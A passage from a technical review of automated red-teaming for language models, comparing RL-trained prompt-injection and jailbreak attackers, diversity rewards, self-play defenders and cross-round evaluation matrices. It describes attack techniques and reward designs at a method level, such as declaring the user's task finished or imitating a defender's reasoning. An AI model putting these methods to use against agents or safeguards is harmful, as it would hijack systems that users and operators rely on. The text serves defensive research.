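| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test cases hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse, although it had two-thirds more attacks to learn from, drawn from twice as many tasks. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

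The test is small. If the two sets of 40 results were independent, two equally robust defenders would differ by eight or more cases about 10% of the time. Agreement in three of four setups adds a little evidence, but the smaller collection would come out ahead in at least three of four setups 31% of the time by chance alone. The researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the rates describe known weak spots, not typical use.

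The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that technique across tasks. Both attackers include a check meant to force variety, but the checks respond to changes in wording, and RL-Hammer satisfied its check with superficial edits.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because both collections were repetitive. Early in training, both stopped adding much that was new, by the researchers' own measure. PISmith's collection wasn't obviously more repetitive than RL-Hammer's. It held about 18.5 working attacks for each task broken, compared with 22.9 in RL-Hammer's. The few techniques that RL-Hammer relied on may have been more similar to the three test attacks. An experiment that isolated the effect of variety would change only the number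 of techniques and keep the number of attacks, the tasks and the amount of training fixed.

### Training on two templates

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment from the same three universities. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on fixed injection templates plus attacks that RL-Hammer had generated against it. The generated attacks clustered on two templates, Important Messages and Tool Knowledge. On an unseen template, InjecAgent, the breach rate rose from 25.7% before training to 30.7% after. Damianakis and Psounis cite this result as evidence that a model trained against a narrow range of attacks learns a narrow defence.

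The rise amounts to 21 more successes in 420 cases, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The wider results are more favorable to the training. Across InjecAgent and four other templates kept out of the fixed training set, the average breach rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of the five were Important Messages and Tool Knowledge, the templates that RL-Hammer's attacks had clustered on, so much of the improvement may have come from attacks that resembled the training data. The agent also completed fewer tasks when not under attack, and doing less gives an attacker fewer chances to succeed.

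He and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with one added requirement, that the defender reason before each action about whether it followed from the user's request.

| Training | Five held-out templates | Adaptive genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Attacks only | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Attacks and reasoning about the task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |

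(Genetic search is an attack that repeatedly mutates injections and keeps the most successful ones.) The reasoning step cut breaches on the held-out templates by nearly four-fifths, even though the attacks were generated in the same way. A defender can therefore become broader by learning a better check as well as by practicing on more varied attacks. If a study changes both at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

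### Rewarding new techniques

After comparing PISmith with RL-Hammer, the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers built PIPETTE. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique the attacker hasn't found before. It then retrains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request.

Off-the-shelf injections succeeded against two small PIPETTE-trained models less than 0.5% of the time on average, according to Zorz. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries did better, breaking at most four of the 40 hard cases (10%) on each of the three models tested this way. Hardening did not reduce Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks. The hardened model finished 64.95% of them, compared with 61.86% for the original.

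He and colleagues use a related reward in their own method, ReTA, and describe it in detail:

1. A language model reads the injection and writes a short account of how it makes the attacker's goal look like part of the agent's work.
2. ReTA turns the account into an embedding and approximates it with a weighted sum of a few entries from a dictionary. Each entry summarizes a technique that recurs in earlier successful attacks.
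3. A judge model reads the chosen entries and scores, from 1 to 5, how completely they explain the new attack.
4. The attacker receives a diversity reward of 1 − (score − 1)/4. A familiar technique earns 0 and an unexplained one earns 1.
5. Every 50 training steps, ReTA adds the successful attacks that scored 1 or 2 to its archive and learns a new dictionary. A technique therefore stops earning the bonus soon after it first works.

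Rewording an attack shouldn't raise the diversity reward, as long as the language model describes both versions the same way. However, an unfamiliar technique that never works is never added to the archive, so it can keep earning the reward. ReTA limits this problem by giving diversity less weight than success.

To test the reward, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it and divided each run into five phases of 50 steps. After each phase, they trained a fresh defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on ChatInject, a template kept out of that training. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a fixed dictionary of known techniques explained each phase's attacks.

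| | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward: explained by known techniques | 0.797 | 0.860 |
| No diversity reward: breach rate on ChatInject | 20% | 25% |
| Diversity reward: explained by known techniques | 0.777 | 0.659 |
| Diversity reward: breach rate on ChatInject | 50% | 20% |

The reward clearly changed what the attacker wrote, but its effect on the defender is harder to judge. The 30-point improvement began from an unusually poor first defender, and the last defender only matched the first one from the other run. The final phases differed by five points, in favor of the varied attacks.

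### Keeping an attacker varied

Most of the other methods build on work published before 2025. Hong and colleagues (2024) added a novelty bonus that was larger for attacks less like earlier ones. Rainbow Teaming, also from 2024, used quality-diversity search. It keeps an archive with a cell for every pairing of a risk category and an attack style, and looks for a strong attack to fill each cell. Because attacks compete only within a cell, one successful technique can't displace all the others, but the archive has no cell for a technique that fits none of the listed styles. DiveR-CT and the method of Beutel, Xiao and colleagues also rewarded distance between embeddings. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) write in *Active Attacks* that such methods improve coverage but can still settle on attacks that are easy to find.

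A further approach trains the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of maximizing it. The target distribution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀(x) is the probability that the original model writes attack *x*, r(x) is the attack's reward and β sets how strongly the attacker should prefer high rewards. Suppose two techniques are equally likely at first and have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. A pure maximizer would end up using only the first. With β at 0.1, the target mix is 73% and 27%, but with β at 0.01 the first technique takes more than 99.99%. So proportional sampling protects variety only if β is large enough.

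GFlowNets are a family of methods that train an attacker to sample attacks in proportion to a target value. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution, but in practice it often narrows to fewer kinds of attack. GFlowNets minimize the squared gap between the log of the attacker's probability for each attack and the log of its target, with a learned constant that scales the targets to sum to one. They can train on stored attacks as well as new ones, which helps the attacker retain techniques it has stopped using. The attacker still has to find an attack before it can learn from it. In an example from Yun and colleagues, a GFlowNet attacker wrote three near-identical requests for help in finding someone's home address.

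#### Active Attacks

Yun and colleagues' solution is to make used-up attacks stop paying. Their method adds three operations to an existing attacker's training:

1. After a fixed number of steps, the defender writes a refusal to every successful prompt collected so far and trains on the pairs.
2. The attacker returns to its original weights, and the loop clears its store of past attacks.
3. The attacker trains again, now against a defender that resists what worked before.

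At the end, a defender trains on the prompts from all the rounds together, so that later rounds don't crowd out earlier ones.

Resetting the attacker addresses the problem described in the previous section, where a technique that still works becomes too rare for training to recover. A reset makes the technique as common as it was in the original model, so it doesn't help if the original model never used it.

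Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against four defenders with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the average breach rate of defenders trained on each attacker's output and then tested with attacks from various red-teaming methods. The results are averaged over three random seeds.

| Source of the training attacks | Average breach rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 60.4% |
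| REINFORCE, success only | 18.5% |
| PPO with a novelty bonus | 17.1% |
| GFlowNet | 9.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 0.3% |

REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Results improved by only 1.4 points with the novelty bonus, which is less than the variation between seeds. Active Attacks made a much larger difference and used 6% more computation.

Yun and colleagues also tested each attacker against the defender trained with the other. The Active Attacks attacker broke the GFlowNet-trained defender 31.28% of the time, while the GFlowNet attacker broke the defender trained with Active Attacks 0.07% of the time. The paper presents the ratio as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two rates come from different attackers facing different defenders, so neither side improved by that factor. The 31% rate is more informative because it means a developer who relied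 on the GFlowNet attacker would have missed many weaknesses that an attacker of the same size could find.

The attackers in these results receive no assigned goal, so they choose what to ask for as well as how to ask. Many of their prompts are plain questions, and Yun and colleagues measure diversity by category of harm, such as privacy or hate. Training on these prompts gives a defender practice in refusing a wider range of topics, which may not help against a familiar request made with an unfamiliar technique. Song and colleagues raise the same problem with earlier attackers that choose their own goals, because those attackers' diversity scores mix variation in topic with variation in the attack.

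### CoFiBreak's gated reward

CoFiBreak, the jailbreak attacker by Song and colleagues, avoids the problem by giving the attacker a fixed goal and rewarding variety in how it pursues that goal. It trains with GRPO on groups of multi-turn attacks. Each attack first gets an effectiveness score:

effectiveness = ½ × alignment × (compliance + detail)

A judge model rates, from 0 to 1, whether the defender's final answer still serves the original goal (alignment), how far the defender complied, and how detailed the answer is. The score is multiplied by alignment, so an attack that drifts to another subject scores zero, however far the defender complies.

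CoFiBreak next checks whether each attack has the required format and exceeds an effectiveness threshold. Only attacks that pass both checks receive diversity rewards, which CoFiBreak computes at two levels.

The *coarse* level concerns strategies. A judge labels each turn of the conversation from a fixed list. Let pₖ be the share of an attack's labels that belong to strategy *k*, and p̄ₖ the average share across qualifying attacks in the group. The reward is

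−Σ pₖ ln p̄ₖ − 0.3 × (−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

The first part rewards an attack for using strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. The second slightly penalizes spreading one attack over many strategies. If strategy X makes up 80% of a group's average and Y makes up 20%, an attack that uses only X scores 0.22, one that uses only Y scores 1.61 and an even mixture scores 0.71. Attacks must be scored individually because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which would cancel out a single diversity score shared by the whole group.

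Labeling by turn also lets the attacker introduce a neglected strategy in one turn while keeping what works in the others.

The *fine* level discourages reuse of the same persona, story or format within a strategy. CoFiBreak uses LEACE to remove the goal from each attack's embedding, then gives two rewards. One is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the closest qualifying attack in the group, and the other is the novelty measure described earlier. CoFiBreak standardizes each reward, then adds them, weighted, to the effectiveness term. A minimum on the standard deviation keeps tiny differences from turning into large rewards.

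Against Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was trained against, CoFiBreak succeeded on 98.8% of AdvBench requests within ten tries. Its diversity score was 2.1 times that of the baseline with a comparable success rate. It also succeeded on 71.0% of requests within ten tries against Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, while TROJail, the most varied of the earlier attackers, succeeded on 11.0%. The most effective strategies differed between models, with fiction prominent against GPT-5-mini and step-by-step questioning against Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that settled on one model's weakness could therefore miss a different weakness in another model.

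The gate protects attack strength, which dropped sharply when Song and colleagues gave ineffective attacks diversity credit too. But it also makes the reward less useful in late rounds. Once the defender resists nearly everything, few attacks qualify, and an untried technique that fails gets no credit for being new. Gated rewards can keep a successful attacker from narrowing, but they are less suited to helping one that has exhausted its repertoire find new attacks. ReTA's reward, by contrast, can encourage exploration when every attack fails, but it also rewards attacks that are merely strange.

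### Defenders trained against adapting attackers

In experiments on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues compared defenders from Self-RedTeam, their self-play method, with defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. The self-play defenders were substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks, which included single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The baseline for the paper's headline figure, a cut in breach rates of up to 95%, is the same models before the extra training, not the defenders trained on fixed attacks.

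The greater variety of self-play attacks, described in the previous section, may have helped the defender. But a self-play defender also faces attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, and the comparison doesn't separate the two benefits.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect broad defenses from self-play. They treat training as a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to lower the defender's safety reward, and they assume that a plain refusal always earns zero. The argument has two steps:

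1. The defender can refuse everything, so its expected reward at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, is at least zero.
2. The attacker can't do better by switching to another prompt, so no prompt gives the defender less than that.

Every response at equilibrium therefore has a reward of at least zero, which means the reward model classifies it as safe. The guarantee covers all prompts, including those that use techniques the attacker has never used.

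Real training can stop well short of a true equilibrium, where no prompt would work better. The breach rate is flat at equilibrium, but it can also flatten because a narrowed attacker has stopped finding better prompts, even if better ones exist. A developer can therefore mistake an exhausted attacker for convergence. Self-RedTeam's attacker relied on a handful of tactics, so the guarantee is more useful as a goal than as a description of the trained model.

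Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 study by Dabas and colleagues, *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, in which robustness to unseen jailbreaks improved as the training data covered more attack skills, with the number of examples held constant. This is the most direct evidence here for the value of variety, because a larger number of attacks can't explain the improvement. However, the study concerns jailbreaks, where the best defense is often to refuse, whereas a defender facing a prompt injection has to ignore the injected instruction and still finish the user's task.

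### When narrow training transfers

Training on a few attack techniques sometimes protects a model against many. SecAlign fine-tuned a model on two simple types of injection and reported that the model also resisted stronger attacks it had not seen. A plausible reason is that the model learned a general rule to disregard instructions in the data it reads, rather than just memorizing the two types.

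The protection did not fully hold against adaptive attackers. In the tests by Yin and colleagues described earlier, PISmith usually broke SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign. ReTA's results show a similar difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, on a smaller scale. On Qwen3-4B, five held-out templates succeeded nearly as often against ReTA (2.9%) as against Meta-SecAlign (3.5%). Six adaptive attacks, each run on 40 cases, succeeded 30 times out of 240 against Meta-SecAlign and 7 times against ReTA. A test with only fixed templates would not have shown most of the benefit of ReTA's training.

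On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the adaptive attacks succeeded 12 times against Meta-SecAlign and 9 times against ReTA, a difference too small to mean much. ReTA also completed slightly fewer clean tasks on both models. Because ReTA adds the reasoning step, even the large difference on Qwen3-4B can't be attributed to varied attacks alone.

### Attack strength and model size

Varied attacks may also be weaker, as happened with AdvGRPO's entropy bonus and AutoPI's taxonomy sweep. The tradeoff depends partly on starting from a strong attack. On IPI Arena, AutoPI's second benchmark, AgentDojo's seed injection broke none of the 41 scenarios. With equal attempts, rewriting that seed broke 12 scenarios using three classes of technique, and the taxonomy sweep broke 14 using four. A developer can also pool the two searches. On AgentDojo, pooling them gave a breach rate of 70.6%, only 3.6 points higher than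 rewriting the seed alone, but the sweep contributed at least 11 techniques that the rewrites had missed. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on either set of attacks, so the value of those extra techniques for defense remains unmeasured.

Strong attacks don't guarantee a strong defender. PISmith broke twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer but produced a weaker defender. Very weak attacks can also hold a defender back, as Paulus and colleagues found when they gave their attacker no practice at attacking. Developers therefore need attacks that are varied and hard enough to expose real failures, which is the case for rewarding diversity only when an attack succeeds.

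Most of these experiments used defenders with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help to produce varied attacks. One easy way to add variety is to give the attacker known techniques at the start. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) starts its attacker with ideas extracted from published jailbreak research, then trains it to find new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that a ready-made database of strategies helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models already knew most of them.

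An attacker that can use many techniques may not keep using them, though. OpenAI's GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Training against several defenders can reduce this problem.

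## Pitting attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other

A developer who saves every version of the attacker and the defender can later test each attacker against each defender. Each attacker writes a new batch of attacks for each defender, and the developer records the breach rates in a matrix with attackers in rows and defenders in columns. If the attacker could try drafts on the defender during training, it should be able to do so here too.

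Suppose attacker 1 faces the original model, defender 1, in round 1. Training on the successful attacks produces defender 2, which faces attacker 2 in round 2, and so on. In a table of every attacker against every defender, the loop's own curve covers only the diagonal cells, where the round numbers match.

Both the attacker and the defender change from one diagonal cell to the next, so either could have caused a fall in attack success. Bader-Natal and Pollack point out in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* that two cells in such a table are comparable only if one side stays the same. Each row keeps the attacker fixed and shows how the defender changed, while each column keeps the defender fixed and shows how the attacker changed. Tava's test against a frozen copy of the original defender is the first column of such a table.

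### Four patterns

The numbers in the next four tables are invented, and bold marks the loop's own results. In this loop, the defender really is getting stronger:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40%** | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| Attacker 2 | 45% | **20%** | 8% | 4% |
| Attacker 3 | 50% | 26% | **10%** | 4% |
| Attacker 4 | 55% | 30% | 14% | **5%** |

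The breach rate falls along every row. It rises down the first column, which shows that the attackers are improving too. The bottom row is the best evidence of hardening, because none of the four defenders had trained on attacker 4's attacks.

In the next loop, the attacker is getting weaker:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40%** | 39% | 41% | 40% |
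| Attacker 2 | 21% | **20%** | 19% | 20% |
| Attacker 3 | 10% | 11% | **10%** | 9% |
| Attacker 4 | 5% | 6% | 5% | **5%** |

The rows are flat, so retraining has achieved nothing measurable. Attacker 1 would break defender 4 as often as it broke the original model.

A defender can also fit only its latest opponent:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **40%** | 10% | 30% | 35% |
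| Attacker 2 | 38% | **20%** | 8% | 30% |
| Attacker 3 | 40% | 32% | **10%** | 4% |
| Attacker 4 | 42% | 35% | 14% | **5%** |

Each defender resists the attacker it has just trained against, but later defenders lose most of that resistance. Defender 4, for example, resists attackers 3 and 4 well but fails about a third of the time against attackers 1 and 2.

All three loops recorded the same curve: 40, 20, 10 and 5%. A developer who saw only the diagonal could not tell them apart.

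In the last example, the loop is cycling. Attackers 1 and 3 use technique X, attackers 2 and 4 use technique Y, and each defender resists only one of the two:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 (X) | **40%** | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Attacker 2 (Y) | 5% | **40%** | 5% | 40% |
| Attacker 3 (X) | 40% | 5% | **40%** | 5% |
| Attacker 4 (Y) | 5% | 40% | 5% | **40%** |

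The diagonal is flat at 40%, which could also happen if both sides were improving at the same pace. The matrix shows that old attacks repeatedly start working again. A developer who tested each new defender only on the attacker it had just trained against would see 5% every time and conclude that every retraining had succeeded.

Real loops usually mix these patterns. To split a fall into its parts, a developer can change one side at a time. In the first matrix, replacing defender 1 with defender 4 lowers attacker 1's breach rate by 37 points, and then replacing attacker 1 with attacker 4 raises it by 2. In the second matrix, the same steps give 0 and −35. (The order of the steps can affect the split, as in the first section's example.)

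### The Red Queen problem

Researchers who evolve competing programs and robots encountered this problem in the 1990s. They call it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. If predators and prey both improve, their scores against each other may not change.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes local progress against current opponents, historical progress against past opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents, including new ones. It reports that most experiments had produced only local progress, because the populations cycled through the same strategies. One side adopts a strategy that beats its opponent's current one, the opponent switches, and after a few more switches the first strategy works again.

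In one experiment, simulated predator and prey robots evolved for 150,000 generations and then competed against opponents from other generations. The final predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Scores between contemporaries had stayed fairly stable, which hid large improvements on both sides. With an ordinary coevolutionary algorithm, robots from later generations did no better against old opponents than against current ones.

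A common remedy for cycling is to keep an archive of past opponents, often called a hall of fame. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) applies the idea to language models, which write programs for a game in which programs try to crash one another. Each new program competes against a growing set of earlier ones.

But training against an archive can cause overfitting. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against a hall of fame kept improving against the archived opponents, yet ended up less effective than robots evolved without one. A defender trained on attacks from every saved attacker could overfit in the same way. Its low breach rates against those attackers would then partly reflect that training, and only attackers it never trained against would provide an independent test.

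Simione and Nolfi's own algorithm evolves 10 robots against 10 of 80 opponents, then ranks the robots by their performance against all 80. Robots that improved against the 10 but got worse against the others tend to drop out. A red-teaming loop could similarly train the defender on some saved attackers and accept the update only if the breach rate also stays the same or falls against the rest.

### Exploitability

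Game theorists measure the weakness of a fixed player by its exploitability, which depends on how well a best response does against it. For a defender D, with a fixed set of goals and a fixed attempt budget,

exploitability of D = highest breach rate any attacker can achieve against D − breach rate at equilibrium

If a perfect defender is possible, the last term is zero and exploitability is the worst-case breach rate. Nobody can compute a best response to a language model, but a developer can approximate one by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it until the attacker's success rate levels off. The breach rate this attacker reaches is a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

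The highest true breach rate in a defender's column is also a lower bound on its worst-case breach rate. In the example of the defender fitted to its latest opponent, the loop recorded 5% for defender 4, but attacker 1 breaches it 35% of the time, so its worst-case rate is at least 35%.

The column's average can hide such a weakness. A defender that fails 5% of the time against each of ten attackers has a worse average than one that fails 40% of the time against one attacker and never against the other nine, but an adversary would rather face the second. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a similar problem with counting wins. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. The paper instead uses a dominance tournament, in which a new champion counts as progress only if it beats every champion already on the list.

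### What Self-RedTeam's theorem promises

The theorem by Liu and colleagues from the previous section implies that a defender at Nash equilibrium has a worst-case breach rate of zero, as judged by the reward model.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. It also leaves out two rewards they use in practice, one for following the output format and one for keeping an attack faithful to the original request. They treat these as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the theorem covers only attackers that stay within them. Training enforces the limits through penalties, so it matches the theorem only approximately.

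A flat curve isn't evidence of equilibrium either, because the attacker may have stopped improving (see the previous section). The harmlessness rate of Self-RedTeam's defender leveled off near 100% during training. Yet in Liu and colleagues' tests, PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, broke the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender on 18.5% of requests. Paulus and colleagues measured 37.2% for the same kind of attack on that defender. Judges can disagree about individual answers, but the rate should be zero at equilibrium, so training almost certainly stopped before reaching it.

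Paulus and colleagues argue that the zero-sum setup is unlikely to approximate an equilibrium well. When the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, so it has less incentive to look for prompts that get harmful help. Their method instead rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

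La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections in *The Attacker in the Mirror*. One is that a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium, if the attacker sends only prompts for which no helpful answer would earn a positive reward. Its breach rate is zero, the same as an ideal defender that helps whenever it safely can. This objection applies more to the idealized game than to Self-RedTeam's training, which penalizes refusals of harmless requests.

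The other objection is that Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, so an update that improves the defender may also weaken the attacker. The breach rate could then fall for both reasons. La Malfa and colleagues instead freeze the base model and train a separate small set of added weights for each role. They tested attackers from both methods on 100 harmful requests against the same untrained model, which amounts to comparing cells within one column.

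| Model size | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 18% | 35% |
| 7 billion parameters | 9% | 24% |

The attackers with separate weights were clearly stronger. That fits the objection, but the two methods also differ in how many weights they train, so weight sharing may not account for the whole gap.

### GPT-Red's saved attackers and defenders

Wallace and colleagues compared checkpoints from different stages of self-play in a smaller, controlled version of GPT-Red's training. The attacker tried to make a small GPT-5 model break a higher-priority instruction, such as one to keep a PIN secret. In these runs, described in the first section, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Simple attempts to override the instructions appeared early, followed by more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's reasoning.

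A dip in the attacker's success could mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. Wallace and colleagues tested each attacker checkpoint on earlier and later defenders, and found that later attackers were better against nearly all of them. So the attacker was not forgetting how to attack, and the dips more likely came from improvements in the defender. The defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily over the run, which supports the same conclusion.

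The comparison measures attackers' strength but gives little information about their variety, because an attacker could do better against every saved defender by perfecting one technique. Tava's attackers became less varied as their success against the original defender rose, so a developer needs measures of diversity alongside the matrix.

When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to collapse.

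Training an attacker against several defenders can help because the defenders have different weaknesses. Suppose technique A works 60% of the time on one defender and 5% on another, while technique B does the reverse. Training only against the first defender gives the attacker little incentive to keep B. If the attacker faces each defender half the time, it succeeds 60% of the time by using the right technique for each but only 32.5% of the time by always using A, so it has an incentive to keep both. A second defender with the same weaknesses as the first would not add that incentive.

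Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for one defender against the other eight. Some transferred poorly, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's own weaknesses. The paper doesn't report diversity scores for matched runs with one defender and with several, so it is unknown how much training against several defenders increases diversity.

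### REDKWEEN and the need for large samples

*REDKWEEN Loop Results* describes a hobby project that built a complete cross-round matrix for about 60 cents of computing. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model attacked an 8-billion-parameter one for ten rounds, making 30 attempts per round to get it to comply with a single harmful request. Breaches fell from 9 in the first round to 1 in the last.

A fall that large would rarely happen by chance, but almost all of it came between the first and second rounds. The second round had 2 successes, and rounds 2 to 10 together had 13 in 270 attempts, with no clear trend.

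The author then matched all ten attackers with all ten defenders, using 10 attacks per pair. Only 27 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded. The last attacker failed against every defender, which the author attributes to a loss of diversity. The last defender had the most breaches, 5 in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for the original model. The author concludes that the last defender was the weakest because retraining on specific attacks had damaged the model's general safety.

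Both explanations are plausible, but the data barely support them:

- If the original and final defenders were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 5 and 1 would occur about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test).
- Across all ten defenders, the numbers of breaches were 1, 3, 3, 0, 3, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 5. Ten equally robust defenders would vary at least this much more than half the time.
- If each of the 27 successes had been equally likely to come from any attacker, the last attacker would have had none about 6% of the time. This is some evidence that it was weaker, but not much.

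The matrix also doesn't reproduce the loop's starting point. The first attacker broke the original defender 9 times in 30 during the loop but at most once in 10 attempts in the matrix. Chance could explain the difference, since a true rate of 30% would produce so few successes about 15% of the time, so the matrix's low figure for the original defender is unreliable. The author's claim that the first attacker beat every defender also can't be right, because one defender had no breaches.

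The table shows roughly how many attacks per defender a developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last column assumes the attacks are spread evenly over ten saved attackers.

| True breach rates | Attacks per defender | Attacks per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 | 8 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 44 |
| 5% and 1% | 285 | 29 |

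REDKWEEN would therefore have needed nearly three times as many attacks to test its claim about the last defender. These numbers are for comparing whole columns, and a developer who wants to compare two individual cells needs the full number in each cell. Near-copies among the attacks raise the requirement further, as explained in the section on estimating unfound attacks.

When each pairing gets only a few attempts, the highest observed breach rate also tends to overstate the defender's true worst case. If a defender's true breach rate is 3% against each of ten attackers, and each attacker makes 10 attempts, at least one pairing will show a breach rate of 10% or more about 95% of the time. Before treating such a result as a weakness, a developer should repeat that pairing with new attacks.

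Bader-Natal and Pollack note that keeping only every *j*th generation reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of *j*². Keeping rounds 1, 4, 7 and 10 shrinks a ten-round matrix from 100 cells to 16. At 285 attacks per defender, that takes 1,140 attacks instead of 2,850. However, this can miss a cycle shorter than the gap between saved rounds.

Running more attacks reduces only the sampling error within one run. To claim that a training method makes defenders forget, a developer also has to repeat the whole loop, because another run could produce different checkpoints. Simione and Nolfi, for example, ran each of their algorithms five times.

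### Attackers from a single loop

All the attackers in the matrix come from the same loop, with the same starting model and the same reward, so they may share the same gaps. If none of them uses technique D from the first section's example, no cell can show the defender's weakness to it.

Adding attackers from another run is a partial remedy. Simione and Nolfi recommend measuring global progress this way, using opponents from a separate run as a validation set. RL-Hammer's attackers settled on different patterns with different random seeds, so even repeating the same loop with a new seed can add techniques, though it is less likely to add ones that the starting model almost never produces.

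La Malfa and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from two methods, again on 100 requests. Their own method gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Its attackers broke Self-RedTeam's defenders 17% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 18% at 7 billion, while Self-RedTeam's attackers broke the defenders with separate weights 6% of the time at both sizes. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Self-RedTeam's defenders are much more permissive, but the two pairings share neither an attacker nor a defender. Their attackers were also two to three times as successful as Self-RedTeam's against the untrained models, which could explain most of the gap. Testing both attackers on both defenders would show how much of the gap comes from the defenders.

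*ACEA* (2026) found that existing evaluation frameworks offered no common way to match any attacker with any defender, so it proposes an arena for such matches. When the attackers come from several sources, each new row can test the defender on techniques its own loop never produced.

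## Testing with attackers kept out of the loop

A held-out attacker is one whose attacks were never used to train the defender or to choose between versions of it. If the defender has only learned to stop the attacker in its own loop, a held-out attacker may still break it easily. The less the two attackers have in common, the more the test can show. The table lists six versions of the test, starting with the least independent.

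| Test | Explanation that a low breach rate rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the loop's attacker | The defender memorized specific texts | It may resist only this attacker's techniques |
| The loop's strongest attacks, withheld from training | It learned to stop only weak attacks | It may resist only this attacker's techniques |
| A withheld family of techniques | It learned only the techniques it trained on | Techniques that nobody listed may work |
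| A fresh attacker trained against the final defender | The loop's attacker had narrowed or stalled | The fresh attacker may share the old one's gaps, or its training may have failed |
| An attacker built on another model or algorithm | The loop's model or method had gaps of its own | A stronger attacker may succeed |
| Human experts who adapt | Automated attackers share a gap | The experts may have lacked time, skill or information |

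### Attacks from the same source

Tests that use new samples, withheld attacks or withheld techniques are easy to run but limited, because the loop's own attacker can supply all three. *TRACER* (2026), a method for training models to resist prompt injections, was tested on new tasks and reworded attacks, but these came from the same attack families used in training. The tests show that the defender did more than memorize texts, and the paper claims robustness only to known or closely related attacks.

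Withholding the strongest attacks, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 according to Wallace and colleagues, is a harder test, but the success rate of those attacks can fall even if the defender hasn't improved. Suppose every attack works half the time, and the developer tries each one four times. About 31% of the attacks will succeed at least three times. If the developer withholds those as the strongest, their average success rate will drop from 80% to 50% when they are next tested against the same defender. To avoid mistaking this drop for progress, the developer should rerun the withheld attacks on the original defender.

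To withhold a family of techniques, a developer has to keep it out of the training attacks themselves, not just out of a list of templates. In the fine-tuning experiment by He and colleagues, two of the five held-out templates resembled attacks that RL-Hammer had generated for training. A developer can check for such overlap by labeling the training attacks by technique.

### New attackers

Most stored attacks can stop working when the target changes. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports that only 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model worked when replayed once against a Llama model with the same defense. The loss may be smaller between two rounds of the same model, but replaying stored attacks still tests the new defender less thoroughly than an attacker that can adjust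 to it.

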